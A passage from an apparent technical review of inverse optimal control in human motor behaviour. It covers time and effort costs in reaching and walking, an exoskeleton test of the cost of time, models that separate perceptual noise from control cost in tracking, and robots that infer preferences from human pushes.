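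Rigoux and Guigon (2012), in *A Model of Reward- and Effort-Based Optimal Decision Making and Motor Control*, take this further by discounting effort as well as reward. They tested their model on choices as well as movements, using an experiment by Stevens and colleagues in which marmosets and tamarins chose between one piece of food 35 cm away and three pieces up to 245 cm away. Marmosets took 0.75 seconds to cover the short distance and 1.84 seconds for the longest. Tamarins took 0.66 and 1.32 seconds.

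The model has two unknowns for each species, the value of reward relative to effort and the rate of discounting. Two durations are just enough to calculate both, so a perfect fit to the durations is not evidence for the model. But Rigoux and Guigon used the calculated values to predict the animals' choices. The model predicted that tamarins would prefer the larger reward at every distance, and that marmosets would prefer it only when it was less than 210 cm away. Both predictions matched the experiment.

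This is a stronger test than a good fit to movement times, because the choices weren't used to set the two unknowns. They were used to set a third number, which controls how random the choices are but not which option the model predicts will be chosen more often. Still, the test covered only two species, and Rigoux and Guigon worked from group averages rather than individual animals. Testing people would be more informative, especially if the reaches and choices came from the same person.

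### Speed on request

People can speed up for reasons other than the cost of time. Jean and Berret (2017), in *On the duration of human movement*, consider what changes when an experimenter asks for slower or faster reaches. They conclude that only one of the possible strategies explains these reaches as well as self-paced ones. In the 2014 slides, the instruction changes the task cost but not the cost of time. Someone told to hurry penalizes every moment away from the target more heavily, and someone told to go slowly penalizes speed.

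When the penalty for being away from the target is very large, the model's movement durations grow with the logarithm of the ratio of distance to target width. This is Fitts's law, which describes how long people take to hit small targets when moving as fast as they can. In inverse optimal control, an analyst who uses only effort and time terms would therefore mistake a participant who felt hurried for one who places a high value on time.

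### Accuracy, and a price below zero

The need for accuracy can have the opposite effect. In the added-mass experiment from the first section, people reached 10 cm to a small target at their own pace. With no added mass, they took 0.78 seconds on average, although 0.66 seconds would have used the least energy. With 3.6 kg added at the hand, they took 0.90 seconds, and the least-energy time was 0.76 seconds.

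*Disentangling the effects of metabolic cost and accuracy on movement speed* gives a formula for energy as a function of duration, so we can calculate the time penalty implied by energy and time alone. At a duration of 0.78 seconds, energy use rises by about 60 joules per additional second, so the implied time penalty is about −60 joules per second.

However, that formula includes the energy the body uses at rest, about 73 joules per second. This energy accumulates whether or not the arm moves, so it already acts as a linear time penalty inside the effort cost. If the analyst subtracts it, the inferred time penalty becomes +13 joules per second. The same durations can thus suggest that people dislike delay or that they like it, depending on whether the analyst includes resting energy in the effort cost.

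The study keeps resting energy in its model and explains the slowness of reaches by the need for accuracy. In the model, people maximise expected reward minus energy, per second. The study measured in a separate experiment how the chance of missing rises with speed, then fitted a single number, the value of a hit. The mean squared error in predicted durations fell from 0.0185 to 0.00014 s². In a further experiment, people slowed down when the target was smaller, which supports this explanation because a time penalty alone doesn't predict it.

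Movement noise may explain the timing of simple pointing without a separate time penalty. *Stochastic optimal feedforward-feedback control determines timing and variability of arm movements* leaves open whether noise can also explain why individuals differ and why rewards speed people up. The large targets and relaxed instructions given to the 38 participants made accuracy less important but didn't remove noise, so some of the inferred time penalty could still reflect that noise.

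### Reaching in orbit

All these calculations assume that people know the mass of their arm. Astronauts move more slowly in space, which an analyst could interpret as a lower time penalty. If the control cost is squared acceleration, a reach that lasts 10% longer implies a time penalty about a third lower. But the astronauts might instead be moving cautiously, or pushing too weakly because they underestimate the mass of a weightless arm.

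Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Kinematic signatures in reaching movements during spaceflight*, tested these two explanations with 12 crew members of the China Space Station. The crew members made 12 cm reaches on a tablet before, during and after their missions, and had to reach the target within 650 milliseconds of its appearance. If they had planned slower reaches, the speed curve should have stretched evenly, with a later peak. If they had underestimated their arm's mass, the first push should have been too weak, with an early peak in speed and corrections afterwards.

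In orbit, the reaches took longer and had lower peak speeds. The peak came earlier relative to the total duration, and slower reaches tended to have more corrections near the end. Reaction times didn't increase, and the reaches remained accurate. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the crew underestimated their arm's mass. Their model predicts an earlier peak in all three directions, but it appeared only in the two where the arm's effective mass is larger. Even so, underestimated mass fits the evidence much better than deliberate slowing does.

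The astronauts were told to reach fast, so these movements don't measure their cost of time. But self-paced movements can also last longer than the person intended, and the formula for g assumes the person chose every duration. Checking the speed curve for late corrections would help detect these cases.

### Walking across a room

People who walk a long way settle into a speed that uses roughly the least energy per metre, which explains their steady speed without a time penalty. But about half of everyday walking bouts are shorter than 16 steps, and people spend a large part of these bouts speeding up and slowing down. On very short walks, they never reach their usual steady speed.

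*Optimization of energy and time predicts dynamic speeds for human walking* (Carlisle and Kuo, 2023) models a whole walking bout, from standing still to standing still. Minimising energy plus a time penalty that grows at a constant rate explained people's changing speeds, and how long they walked, better than minimising energy per metre. Unlike in the reaching studies, the model must also explain the speed curve of each bout, so errors in the energy term are harder to mask by adjusting the time penalty.

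A linear time penalty in walking is compatible with an S-shaped one in reaching. A penalty per second that rises and falls within the first two seconds could be almost constant over a longer walk. Or the S shape might come from the effort costs used for reaching, as the comparison with force rate suggests. Researchers could investigate this by inferring the penalty per second from walks of many different lengths without assuming that it is constant.

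### Slowness in Parkinson's disease

People with Parkinson's disease typically move too slowly for the distance they have to cover. *Computational Modeling of Parkinson's Disease Across Scales* describes two ways to model this. Patients may underestimate what they lose by taking longer, or they may give more weight to effort. Durations can't distinguish these explanations, because in the simple reaching model, halving the time penalty or doubling the weight on effort makes every reach take 19% longer.

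*Moving, fast and slow* (Herz and Brown, 2023) reviews experiments that also measured choices and forces. In one, by Le Bouc and colleagues, patients without medication were less willing to squeeze hard for more money. This reluctance was associated with apathy, while their slowness was associated with how quickly their muscles built up force, whatever the reward. A study of seven patients by Mazzoni and colleagues had suggested that patients can move at normal speed but are reluctant to use the energy. Herz and Brown doubt this because very slow movements use more energy.

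Patients are also slow to relax their grip. Letting go quickly would save both time and effort, so neither a low time penalty nor a high effort cost can explain this slowness. Herz and Brown suggest that the disease makes it harder to switch between holding still and moving. An analyst whose model includes only effort and time would have to attribute that difficulty to one or the other.

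## An exoskeleton experiment that tests the cost of time

A cost of time calculated from self-paced movements always fits those movements, so testing it requires predicting behaviour in new conditions. In *The value of time in the invigoration of human movements*, Verdel, Bruneau and colleagues (2023) inferred a cost of time from ordinary forearm movements. They then used a robotic exoskeleton to make saving time take a lot of effort in upward movements and almost none in downward ones. The inferred cost predicted the average participant's behaviour well in both directions, although other costs that grow with duration could have produced the same behaviour.

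### Why drag tests more than added mass

The simplest way to change how much effort a reach takes is to make the arm heavier. Suppose a hand moves across a table and effort is squared force. For a given duration, doubling the mass then raises the effort exactly as much as doubling the distance. If the cost of time is the same for near and far targets, a 20 cm reach with twice the mass should therefore last as long as a 40 cm reach with the normal mass. The prediction is the same if effort is defined as the squared rate of change of force, because that also depends on mass times distance. Adding mass can therefore test whether the cost of time is the same for both targets, but it can't show which definition of effort is right.

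Drag, a resistance that grows with speed, can reveal that an analyst has assumed the wrong measure of effort. Suppose a person's effort is squared force and every second adds the same penalty, but the analyst assumes that effort is the squared rate of change of force. The analyst can still fit the person's free reaches perfectly. If drag is so strong that almost all the force goes into overcoming it, the person's effort is proportional to d²/T, where d is the distance of the reach and T is its duration. The analyst's formula gives d²/T³ instead, and the analyst predicts durations that are 40% too short.

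### The design

Twelve healthy young adults raised and lowered the right forearm to point at targets on a screen. They wore an exoskeleton with every joint locked except the elbow. In the baseline session, the exoskeleton's motors cancelled its own weight and inertia as far as possible, so participants could move almost freely. Each participant made 64 movements at their preferred pace, over four distances from 8.75° to 35°.

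As in the shoulder experiment, movement duration increased linearly with distance. People who moved quickly upward also moved quickly downward (correlation 0.97). Verdel and colleagues applied Berret and Jean's method to the average line relating duration to distance, with the squared rate of change of elbow torque as the effort cost, and obtained an S-shaped cost of time. They also measured how hard each person could push and pull.

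In the test session, the robot moved the forearm smoothly over 17.5° or 35°, taking between 100% and 600% of the participant's preferred duration. Participants started each movement by pressing a button with the left hand. If they did nothing during an upward movement, the robot lifted the forearm to the target.

A participant who got more than about 1° ahead of the robot lost its help and met resistance instead. The resistance grew with the difference between the actual and planned speeds, and was greater for stronger people. The participant also had to move the exoskeleton itself, which had about seven times the inertia of the forearm. On the way down, the weight of the relaxed arm was enough to get ahead of the robot, so participants could save time without pushing. Near the target, the robot took over again in both directions, so hurrying couldn't cause a miss.

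The researchers compared the time-effort model with two models in which the duration is fixed in advance. When the robot is slower than the person, they predict different behaviour:

| Model | On the way up | On the way down |
|---|---|---|
| Time-effort trade-off | Push, but accept a slower movement than in the baseline session | Stay nearly inactive and let gravity save time |
| Robot's duration | Let the robot lift the arm | Hold the arm back to stay with the robot |
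| Preferred duration | Push as hard as necessary to keep the usual pace | Push down as hard as necessary to keep the usual pace |

### What the participants did

Whenever the robot was slower than their preferred pace, participants moved much faster than the robot. But they didn't return to their usual pace, and they slowed down somewhat as the robot got slower. On the way up, they also pushed harder when the robot was slower. Participants were therefore not following a rule of always pushing equally hard or always taking the same time.

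At the slowest setting, participants did an average of 7.05 joules of work on the robot in each 35° lift. Raising the forearm in an ordinary movement takes 1.42 joules. The reported rates of work imply that the lift took about 1.6 seconds, compared with 1.2 seconds at the preferred pace and 7 seconds at the robot's pace.

We can use these numbers to estimate how much extra work the participants would accept to save a second. Going from 7 seconds to 1.6 took less than 2 joules per second saved. Going from 1.6 to 1.2 would have raised the work to about 12 joules, or roughly 10 joules per second saved. If people judged effort by mechanical work, the amount they would accept at their chosen pace would lie between these two rates. The handle experiment gives good reason to doubt that they do, so this estimate only illustrates the trade-off.

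On the way down, participants pressed on the robot with a force of 8.59% of their maximum, almost exactly the 8.62% that the weight of the forearm and hand would produce. The force stayed about the same however slow the robot was. The work was 0.68 joules for the small movement, close to the 0.71 joules available from gravity. The match was less exact for the large movement, at 1.14 joules out of 1.42. Participants stopped actively pushing when gravity could supply the force, so they had evidently not learned to push whenever they wanted to save time.

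### How good was the prediction?

The time-effort model had the smallest average errors for force and work. The model that kept the robot's duration predicted the wrong direction for the force, and the model that kept the preferred duration overestimated both force and work. The time-effort model also predicted durations best, except for the small downward movements, for which its predictions were slightly too long. Verdel and colleagues suggest that brief mechanical effects in the exoskeleton's motors matter more when a movement is short. If so, the misspecification would be in the model of the robot rather than in the participants' costs.

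The researchers didn't adjust the cost of time to the test data, but they compared the model with only two extreme alternatives, and many intermediate strategies would do better than either. A harder test would compare it with other trade-offs, such as one with a constant cost per second or a different effort cost. Drag should help distinguish them.

The prediction for the large upward movements also relies on extrapolation. The longest baseline movements covered 35°, and participants took more time to lift the forearm that far against the resistance. The model therefore used a part of the cost-of-time curve that came from the S-shaped formula rather than from measured durations. The prediction's success somewhat supports the formula up to about 1.6 seconds, but hardly at all beyond that.

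With 12 participants, small differences between the models could be due to chance. The main pattern is more convincing because the effects were large and every participant worked to save time on the way up. Still, they moved only one joint and had no need to be accurate, so we can't tell from the results how people would trade time against effort in a task such as pouring a drink.

The researchers also inferred a single cost of time for the group. They scaled the task to each person's pace and strength, and found that people with a faster natural pace were no more willing than slower people to save time or spend energy. The experiment therefore supports a prediction about the average person, but it doesn't show that a cost of time inferred for one individual would predict that individual's behaviour.

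### Is it really a cost of time?

Verdel and colleagues acknowledge that any cost that grows with duration could explain the results. For example, participants could leave earlier if they moved faster. Forty large movements at the slowest setting would have taken nearly five minutes at the robot's pace, but took only about one minute at the pace people chose. The shoulder experiment avoided this problem by giving every block a fixed duration.

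Resting energy is another candidate, since it also acts as a time penalty. If muscles are about 25% efficient, the extra work of a fast lift uses roughly 30 joules of metabolic energy. At the resting rate of 73 joules per second from the added-mass experiment, the body would use nearly 400 joules in the time saved.

The model also assumes that the exoskeleton changes the effort but not the reward for reaching the target. *Biomechanics do not predict perceptual and cognitive consequences of force augmentation* (2026) provides some independent support for this assumption. Participants chose between high-effort and low-effort options. Assistance from an exosuit (a soft exoskeleton) changed their choices, but the researchers found no evidence that it changed how strongly the size of the reward influenced those choices.

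*How individual vigor shapes human–human physical interaction* later repeated the basic test on the wrist, with 20 people and two levels of drag. A cost of time inferred from movements without drag again predicted the duration and work of movements with drag, but again only for an average participant. People who were fast without drag also tended to be fast with it, and differences between people accounted for 81% of the variance in their relative speed. A person's pace relative to others thus seems to carry over when the effort changes.

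The researchers then connected the participants in pairs through a virtual elastic band. Without drag, both partners moved faster than they had alone. At one distance, the slower partners typically moved 30% faster and the faster partners 20%. The researchers explain this by adding a cost, which builds up during the movement, for unpredictable changes in the force between the partners. An analyst who considered only effort and time would conclude that the participants had become more impatient. The slower partners also stayed faster for 100 movements after the researchers disconnected them, so even a correct estimate of someone's cost of time may no longer hold after practice.

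### Help that is too slow

In the forearm experiment, people did several times their usual work because the robot, which could have done all the lifting, was too slow for them. Verdel and colleagues warn that wearers may fight an assistive device that is too slow, or refuse to use it.

Some existing devices slow people down. In *Effects of back-support exoskeletons with different functional mechanisms on trunk muscle activity*, one motorised exoskeleton lengthened the time to lift a box by 0.92 seconds (30%) and the time to lower it by 0.65 seconds (21%), apparently because its motors couldn't keep up with the wearers' hips. The study recommends motors that at least match people's preferred speed. This is a sensible default, but people may accept a slower device if it saves them enough effort. An inferred cost of time could help a designer estimate how much slowing they would accept.

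Lakmazaheri, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing exoskeleton assistance to improve walking speed and energy economy*, came close to using such a cost. Ten adults over 65 walked at a comfortable speed with motorised ankle exoskeletons, while a computer searched for the pattern of assistance that minimised

(time per metre / normal time per metre)² + (metabolic rate / normal metabolic rate)²

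Here "normal" means walking in ordinary shoes, and the metabolic rate excludes energy used at rest. The researchers gave the two terms equal weight because nobody knew how older adults themselves weigh speed against energy. The weights can change which setting ranks higher. Suppose one setting makes a person 10% faster with no change in metabolic rate, and another lowers the metabolic rate by 10% with no change in speed. With equal weights, the computer ranks the energy-saving setting slightly ahead (1.81 against 1.83). If the person cares twice as much about time, the faster setting is clearly better (2.65 against 2.81).

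The participants walked 8% faster with the optimised assistance than with the same exoskeletons switched to zero torque, and their metabolic rate was 19% lower. Compared with ordinary shoes, they were 4% faster and used 13% less energy, but neither difference was statistically significant. It is unclear how much the search contributed, because the optimised settings were, on average, close to a standard pattern of assistance, which the final session didn't include.

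The search could provide data for inverse optimal control. Each person tried 96 patterns of assistance, and if these changed how much energy it took to walk faster, the speeds the person chose would contain some information about their own cost weights. In *Inferring Human-Robot Performance Objectives During Locomotion*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2022) infer a quadratic cost from people walking with a wearable robot, but this cost describes the person and the robot together, so it doesn't directly show what the person wants.

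Other researchers infer which settings a wearer prefers, without separate terms for time and effort. In *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization* (2026), leg assistance chosen this way lowered metabolic cost by 8.6% to 13.0% in three tasks, and by 4.5% on an 800-metre outdoor walk, compared with wearing no exoskeleton. *Context-Continuous Preference Learning for Exoskeleton Personalization* (2026) uses a wearer's preferences under some operating conditions to predict their preferences under others. This improved the predictions when the wearer gave little feedback, but studies with people have yet to show whether it improves assistance.

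So wearers can benefit from personalised assistance, but there still seems to be no evidence that they benefit from assistance based on an inferred cost of time. Designers who instead test assistance in simulation have to assume a cost function for the wearer. *Testing Simulated Assistance Strategies on a Hip Knee Ankle Exoskeleton* warns that if this assumption is wrong, the simulated muscle coordination and energy use can differ from the real ones.

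Muscle recordings alone probably can't supply the missing effort cost, because muscular demands and perceived fatigue didn't fully explain how assistance changed people's choices over time in the exosuit experiment. Medrano, Thomas and colleagues (2023), in *The economic value of augmentative exoskeletons and their assistance*, measured the value of assistance more directly by having participants bid in an auction for payment to continue walking. If assistance makes walking less unpleasant, people should accept less money to continue. Such bids could help check a cost inferred from movement, although they would combine effort, discomfort and the desire to finish.

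## Tracking a moving target: separating effort from poor sight

The participants in the exoskeleton experiment aimed at stationary targets. When a target moves unpredictably, a person may lag behind it because they find corrections effortful, because they see the target poorly, or because they expect it to move less than it does. An analyst who leaves out one of these causes will attribute its effects to the others. Several methods from the 2020s are designed to separate the causes using both the delay and the small random deviations in the person's movements.

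### Three people with the same delay

Suppose a target moves left or right by a random amount at every time step, with a standard deviation of 1 mm, and a person follows it with a cursor. A simple model of this task has four parts:

1. The person sees the target's position with a random error of standard deviation σ, the perceptual noise.
2. They move their estimate of the position a fraction K of the way towards what they have just seen. This rule is a Kalman filter, the most accurate way to estimate the position if all errors follow normal distributions. The best K is small if σ is large compared with s, the typical step that the person expects the target to take.
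3. They move the cursor a fraction L of the way towards their estimate. The best L minimises the squared distance between cursor and target plus c times the squared control, so it is small if the control-cost weight c is large.
4. The hand adds a random error of its own, the motor noise.

The best fractions satisfy

σ²/s² = (1 − K)/K² and c = (1 − L)/L²

The two formulas have the same form, which is why poor sight and costly control look so similar. K determines how quickly the estimate follows the target, and L how quickly the cursor follows the estimate. Swapping their values doesn't change the cursor's average path. Now compare three people:

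| Person | Perceptual noise σ | Expected step s | Control-cost weight c | K | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1.4 mm | 1 mm | 12 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Ben | 3.5 mm | 1 mm | 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Chloe | 1.4 mm | 0.4 mm | 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Anna sees well but finds control effortful, Ben sees poorly, and Chloe wrongly expects the target to move very little. All three follow the target with the same average delay.

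Ben's perceptual errors make his cursor wander around the average path with a standard deviation of 1.1 mm, compared with 0.5 mm for Anna. If Anna also had an unsteady hand, her total deviation could match Ben's, but its timing would differ. Perceptual errors affect the cursor gradually because they pass through both K and L, whereas hand errors move it immediately. If Anna's hand is unsteady and Ben's is steady, the correlation between deviations at successive time steps is 0.78 for her and 0.91 for him, so we can tell them apart with a long enough recording.

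Chloe is harder to tell from Anna, because their perceptual errors affect the cursor in exactly the same way. They differ only in how quickly they correct errors made by their own hands. Anna corrects a quarter of the error at each step, and Chloe corrects half. If both had perfectly steady hands, no recording of this task could distinguish Anna's high control cost from Chloe's false belief.

An analyst who leaves out the control cost has to set L to 1 and attribute Anna's whole delay to poor sight. Matching her average delay then requires a σ of 4.5 mm, more than three times the true value. But such poor sight would also make the cursor wander three times as much as it does, so a fit to the whole recording would probably give a smaller σ.

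### From a recorded track to a likelihood

Straub and Rothkopf (2022), in *Putting perception into action with inverse optimal control for continuous psychophysics*, use a model of this kind to analyse experiments. The analyst knows where the target and the cursor were at every moment, but not what the participant saw or believed. For any given set of parameters, the calculation goes as follows:

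1. Compute the best K and L for these parameters.
2. Start with a normal distribution over the participant's estimate of the target's position.
3. Use it to predict the next cursor position, and note how probable the recorded position was.
4. Update the distribution. If the cursor went further right than predicted, the participant probably believed that the target was further right.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the recording ends, and multiply the probabilities.

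The product is the likelihood of the recording. Straub and Rothkopf combine it with a prior over the parameters to infer which values are plausible, so one fit estimates perceptual noise, motor noise and control cost together. They fix the weight on tracking error and infer the weight on control.

In simulations, two minutes of tracking located the perceptual noise between 0.8 and 1.3 times its true value, with 95% probability. In earlier simulations by other researchers, 800 trials of a standard perceptual test, which take about 20 minutes, gave a range of 0.6 to 1.6. The comparison is somewhat biased towards tracking, because the simulated participants behaved exactly as the fitted model assumes.

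### How good is the estimate of perceptual noise?

Straub and Rothkopf reanalysed a 2015 experiment by Bonnen and colleagues, who had introduced tracking as a quick way to measure perception. This approach, called continuous psychophysics, replaces hundreds of separate judgements with a continuous response. Three people used a mouse to follow a blurred blob that moved randomly against a noisy background. The blob's width varied between six values, which made it easier or harder to see. They also took a two-interval forced-choice test, in which they compared the positions of two blobs shown one after the other.

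Bonnen and colleagues had estimated perceptual noise from the tracking data with a Kalman filter alone, and their estimates were much larger than those from the forced-choice test. Straub and Rothkopf compared this model with three others, each of which adds something to the one before:

| Model | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Kalman filter | Perceptual noise only |
| Optimal actor | Motor noise and uncertainty about the cursor's position |
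| Bounded actor | A control cost |
| Subjective actor | Possibly false beliefs about how the target moves |

For the five easier blobs, the Kalman filter model estimated perceptual noise at an average of 3.46 times the forced-choice value, and the subjective-actor model at 2.39 times. For the faintest blob, the factors were 5.87 and 4.40. The Kalman filter model leaves out motor noise, control cost and false beliefs, which raised its estimate for the easier blobs by roughly 45% relative to the subjective-actor model.

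This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the control cost, but the simulations help to do so. When the simulated participants had a control cost, the optimal-actor model overestimated their perceptual noise even though it allows for motor noise, and the Kalman filter model overestimated it more.

The original article reported much better agreement, with factors of 1.73 and 1.20. Straub and Rothkopf (2024), in *Correction*, explain that their code multiplied the forced-choice estimates by √2 instead of dividing by it, which made the estimates twice as large as they should have been. They write that none of the conclusions change qualitatively. The ranking of the models does stay the same, but the best model removes less than half of the discrepancy with the corrected figures, compared with almost three quarters with the original ones.

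Forced-choice tests aren't a perfect standard either, and different versions often give different results. But having to remember the first blob should raise the forced-choice estimate, so memory can't explain why the tracking estimate is higher. Straub and Rothkopf suggest that people may give up following a very faint blob even when they can still see it, or may combine what they see over a longer time. Their model also treats perceptual errors in successive frames, 60 per second, as independent, which they acknowledge is a simplification and which may affect the comparison.

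The evidence that people have a control cost is stronger than the evidence for any exact value of perceptual noise. The two models without a control cost had the lowest predictive accuracy, and the subjective-actor model had the highest for all three people, even after a penalty for its extra parameters. It also reproduced the recorded relationship between the cursor's velocity and the target's much more closely, with a correlation of 0.86 compared with 0.61 for the Kalman filter model. Two of the three people seemed to believe, wrongly, that the target tended to keep moving in the same direction.

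In a second experiment, three people followed a target with a finger. The subjective-actor model was best for two of them and the bounded-actor model for the third. The subjective-actor model was also best for a person, two macaques and a marmoset who followed a moving pattern with their eyes.

The fitted control cost represents anything that discourages large movements. It may include mental effort as well as the work of moving the hand, and tracking data alone don't show how much each contributes. *Continuous psychophysics for two-variable experiments* proposes a model with fewer parameters, which makes it easier to study two properties of the stimulus at once.

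### Noise that grows with the command

In the tracking model, motor noise has a constant size. But people's movements become more variable as their motor commands get larger, and this can look like a control cost. Suppose someone makes a single movement towards a target at distance d. They choose a command u and land there on average, with a random error of standard deviation κu. With a control cost of cu², the expected total cost is

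(d − u)² + κ²u² + cu²

and the best command is

u = d/(1 + κ² + c)

A person with an error of 20% (κ = 0.2) and no control cost should aim at 9.6 cm to reach a target 10 cm away, because larger commands cause larger errors. An analyst who assumes constant noise would infer a control-cost weight of 0.04. The analyst can avoid this mistake by using the spread of the person's endpoints, which gives κ, as well as their average.

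Karg, Stoll and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse Stochastic Optimal Control for Linear-Quadratic Gaussian and Linear-Quadratic Sensorimotor Control Models*, show that the same is true of longer movements in linear systems. The average path depends only on the costs when the noise is constant, but it also depends on the noise when the noise grows with the command. In that case, an analyst needs to know the noise to explain even the average movement.

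Schultheis, Straub and Rothkopf (2021), in *Inverse Optimal Control Adapted to the Noise Characteristics*, had already developed a likelihood for this kind of noise. The exact distribution of the next position is no longer normal, so they approximate it by a normal distribution with the same mean and variance.

In simulated reaches with one joint, the method recovered the weights on control, final velocity and final acceleration with a typical error of 0.027 in the logarithm of a weight. The error rose to 1.766 when the analysis ignored the fact that noise grows with the command, and was still 0.702 when it assumed constant noise of the correct average size. If these are natural logarithms, the typical errors in the weights are about 3%, a factor of 5.8 and a factor of 2.

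In these tests, the analyst knew exactly how noisy the simulated arm was. Schultheis and colleagues argue that researchers often have good noise models for the tasks they study, but an error in the assumed noise would probably affect the inferred control cost. They also fitted a rhesus monkey's reaches, and simulations with the inferred costs looked much like the recordings. So the method can fit real movements, but there was no independent measure of the monkey's costs to check the inferred costs against.

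### Bent joints and dark rooms

A real arm isn't a linear system, because the effect of a torque on the hand depends on the angles of the joints. Straub, Schultheis and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems disentangles perceptual uncertainty*, handle this by treating the system as linear close to the recorded movement. In each of four tasks, they estimated the control cost, the cost of a nonzero final velocity, the motor noise and the perceptual noise. They compared their method with a maximum-entropy method that has no explicit model of what the person can see. The median relative errors were:

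| Simulated task | Method with perceptual noise | Maximum-entropy method |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching with a two-joint arm | 11% | 93% |
| Walking to a target | 31% | 199% |
| Controlling a pendulum | 12% | 221% |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 41% | 382% |

The advantage is large but not surprising, since the simulated people had exactly the kind of noise that the better method assumes. With a typical error of 41%, even a successful method can leave considerable uncertainty about any one person.

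Straub and colleagues give a more telling example, in which a person has to reach a target in a partly dark room. The further the person is from a lamp, the less accurately they can see where they are. The person first walks towards the lamp, away from the target, then turns round and walks to the target.

The simulated person had no preference for being near the lamp and went there only to see better. The new method recovered this correctly, while the maximum-entropy method inferred a preference for the bright side of the room. An analyst who ignores poor sight can therefore infer a goal that the person doesn't have, as well as a wrong control cost.

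### What still trades off

The more parameters the analyst leaves free, the more combinations of them can fit the data. In *Bi-Level-Based Inverse Stochastic Optimal Control*, Karg, Hess and colleagues (2023) jointly estimate 8 cost weights and 16 noise parameters for a simulated hand movement. Their bilevel method compares both the average movement and its variability with the data.

The search easily gets stuck. In one test, only 692 of 20,000 random starting points led to a best fit. Karg and colleagues skipped starting points that looked unpromising, which cut the average computing time from about 20 hours with their previous method to 37 minutes. All ten runs reached a nearly perfect fit.

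A nearly perfect fit doesn't guarantee correct parameters, though. The overall scale of the cost weights remains undetermined because the randomness here comes from noise, not from the person's choices. When the search ended at a solution that wasn't the best one, it still scored above 98% on Karg and colleagues' measure of fit. With a limited number of real recordings, an analyst might not be able to tell such a solution from the correct one. Karg and colleagues tested the new method only in simulation, although *Validation of Stochastic Optimal Control Models for Goal-Directed Human Movements* (2022) applies their earlier method to human drivers.

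A better experiment can help separate the parameters more than a better search can. Straub and Rothkopf let perceptual noise differ between the six blob widths but assumed that each person's control cost, motor noise and beliefs stayed the same. If they did, any difference in tracking between the blobs must come from sight, which makes the parameters easier to tell apart. They acknowledge that this assumption may be wrong for very faint blobs.

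These ambiguities could matter in medicine. *Study protocol TransTAM* describes the method as a way to measure motor variability, behavioural costs and beliefs from a few minutes of data in research on emotional disorders. It cites studies which found that patients with major depression have a higher subjective cost of physical effort than healthy people. But a patient like Chloe, who expects the target to move very little, could seem to have a high control cost if the analyst assumed her beliefs were correct.

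### Does precision have a price?

All of these methods treat a person's noise as fixed. If it were fixed, people who move faster for a reward should become less accurate, because faster movements need larger commands, which are noisier. But Manohar, Chong and colleagues (2015) found in *Reward Pays the Cost of Noise Reduction in Motor and Cognitive Control* that reward can make people faster and more precise at once.

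In one experiment, 39 healthy people were asked to look as quickly as possible at a target and to ignore a distractor that lit up just before it. A recorded voice announced each trial's maximum reward of 0, 10 or 50 pence. With 50 pence at stake, peak eye velocity rose from 452 to 474 degrees per second and reaction time fell from 281 to 271 milliseconds. The endpoints of the eye movements also became less variable, and people looked at the distractor less often. The effects were small, but the people who sped up most also tended to have the largest drop in variability.

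Manohar and colleagues explain this by adding a cost of precision. In their model, a person chooses both a force and a level of precision, each with a quadratic cost. Force makes the movement faster but noisier, and precision reduces the noise. A larger reward can justify more of both, but the model predicts that very impatient people will put so much into speed that their movements become more variable. The model fitted the data better than versions in which reward changed only force or only precision.

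The researchers also tested 19 people with Parkinson's disease and 22 people of similar age without it. Reward increased the patients' speed less than the other group's, and the model gave the patients a higher cost of precision. This is another possible reason for their slowness, besides a low time penalty and a high effort cost, but the difference was only modestly significant (p = 0.034).

It isn't clear what people sacrifice to reduce noise. They might tense opposing muscles to stiffen a limb, which uses energy and would belong in an ordinary control cost. Or they might attend more closely and risk missing something else. Either way, the noise an analyst measures at one level of reward may not apply at another.

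Suppose an experimenter pays Anna more to track the target, so that she cares four times as much about staying close to it, and she also watches it more closely, which halves the variance of her perceptual errors. An analyst who still uses her old perceptual noise would attribute the whole reduction in her delay to a change in her priorities, and would conclude from her new average delay that she cares almost seven times as much as before. Estimating her perceptual noise separately at each level of pay would avoid this mistake but would require more data.

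## Pushing a robot arm: correcting a robot when pushing is costly

People who track a target have to keep moving, so their control cost shows up as delay. Someone watching a robot can instead do nothing, which takes no effort. If they push the robot anyway, they probably think it is doing the task wrongly, and the robot can use the push to learn what they want. How much it should learn from a push of a given size depends on how much effort the push took. The best-known method starts from an explicit effort penalty, but its final learning rule doesn't include that penalty.

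### Why a push is informative

In 2017, Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues, in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, considered a robot that carries a mug to a table next to its owner. The robot carries the mug too high, and the owner pushes the arm down. Most robots at the time treated such a push as a disturbance. They gave way and then returned to their planned path as soon as the person let go. Bajcsy and colleagues instead assume that the person has this reward in mind:

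r = θ·φ − λ‖u_h‖²

Here φ lists known features of the task, such as the mug's height and tilt, and θ contains their weights, which only the person knows. The person's push is u_h, and λ is the weight on effort. Earlier robots could infer from joystick input which object a person was aiming for, but this model also covers preferences about how to reach it.

If the robot is already doing the task as well as possible, a push takes effort and can't improve the task, so the person leaves the robot alone. Otherwise, a push is worthwhile if it improves the task by more than the effort penalty, λ‖u_h‖². Because this penalty is quadratic, it is almost zero for a tiny push, so some push is worthwhile however small the mistake. Taken literally, the model therefore implies that a robot nobody touches is doing the task as well as possible. People probably also mind having to intervene at all.

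### A push of 4 centimetres

Suppose a person wants the arm to move 10 cm lower. They choose the shift x that minimises

(10 − x)² + λx²

so they push it down by 10/(1 + λ). With λ = 1.5, they push 4 cm. This brings their total cost down from 100 to 60.

Given λ, a learner multiplies the push by 1 + λ to infer the correction the person wants. For a 4 cm push, it infers 4 cm if it ignores effort, 6 cm if it assumes λ = 0.5, and 16 cm if it assumes λ = 3. All three explanations predict the same 4 cm push, so repeating the experiment under the same conditions can't distinguish them.

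Changing the robot's stiffness could. Under impedance control, the usual method for robots that people touch, the arm behaves as if a spring and a damper connected it to its planned path. Holding it away from the path takes a force proportional to the stiffness. If effort is squared force, halving the stiffness therefore divides λ by four:

| What the person wants | λ at normal stiffness | Push at normal stiffness | Push at half stiffness |
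|---|---|---|---|
| 4 cm | 0 | 4 cm | 4.0 cm |
| 6 cm | 0.5 | 4 cm | 5.3 cm |
| 10 cm | 1.5 | 4 cm | 7.3 cm |
| 16 cm | 3 | 4 cm | 9.1 cm |

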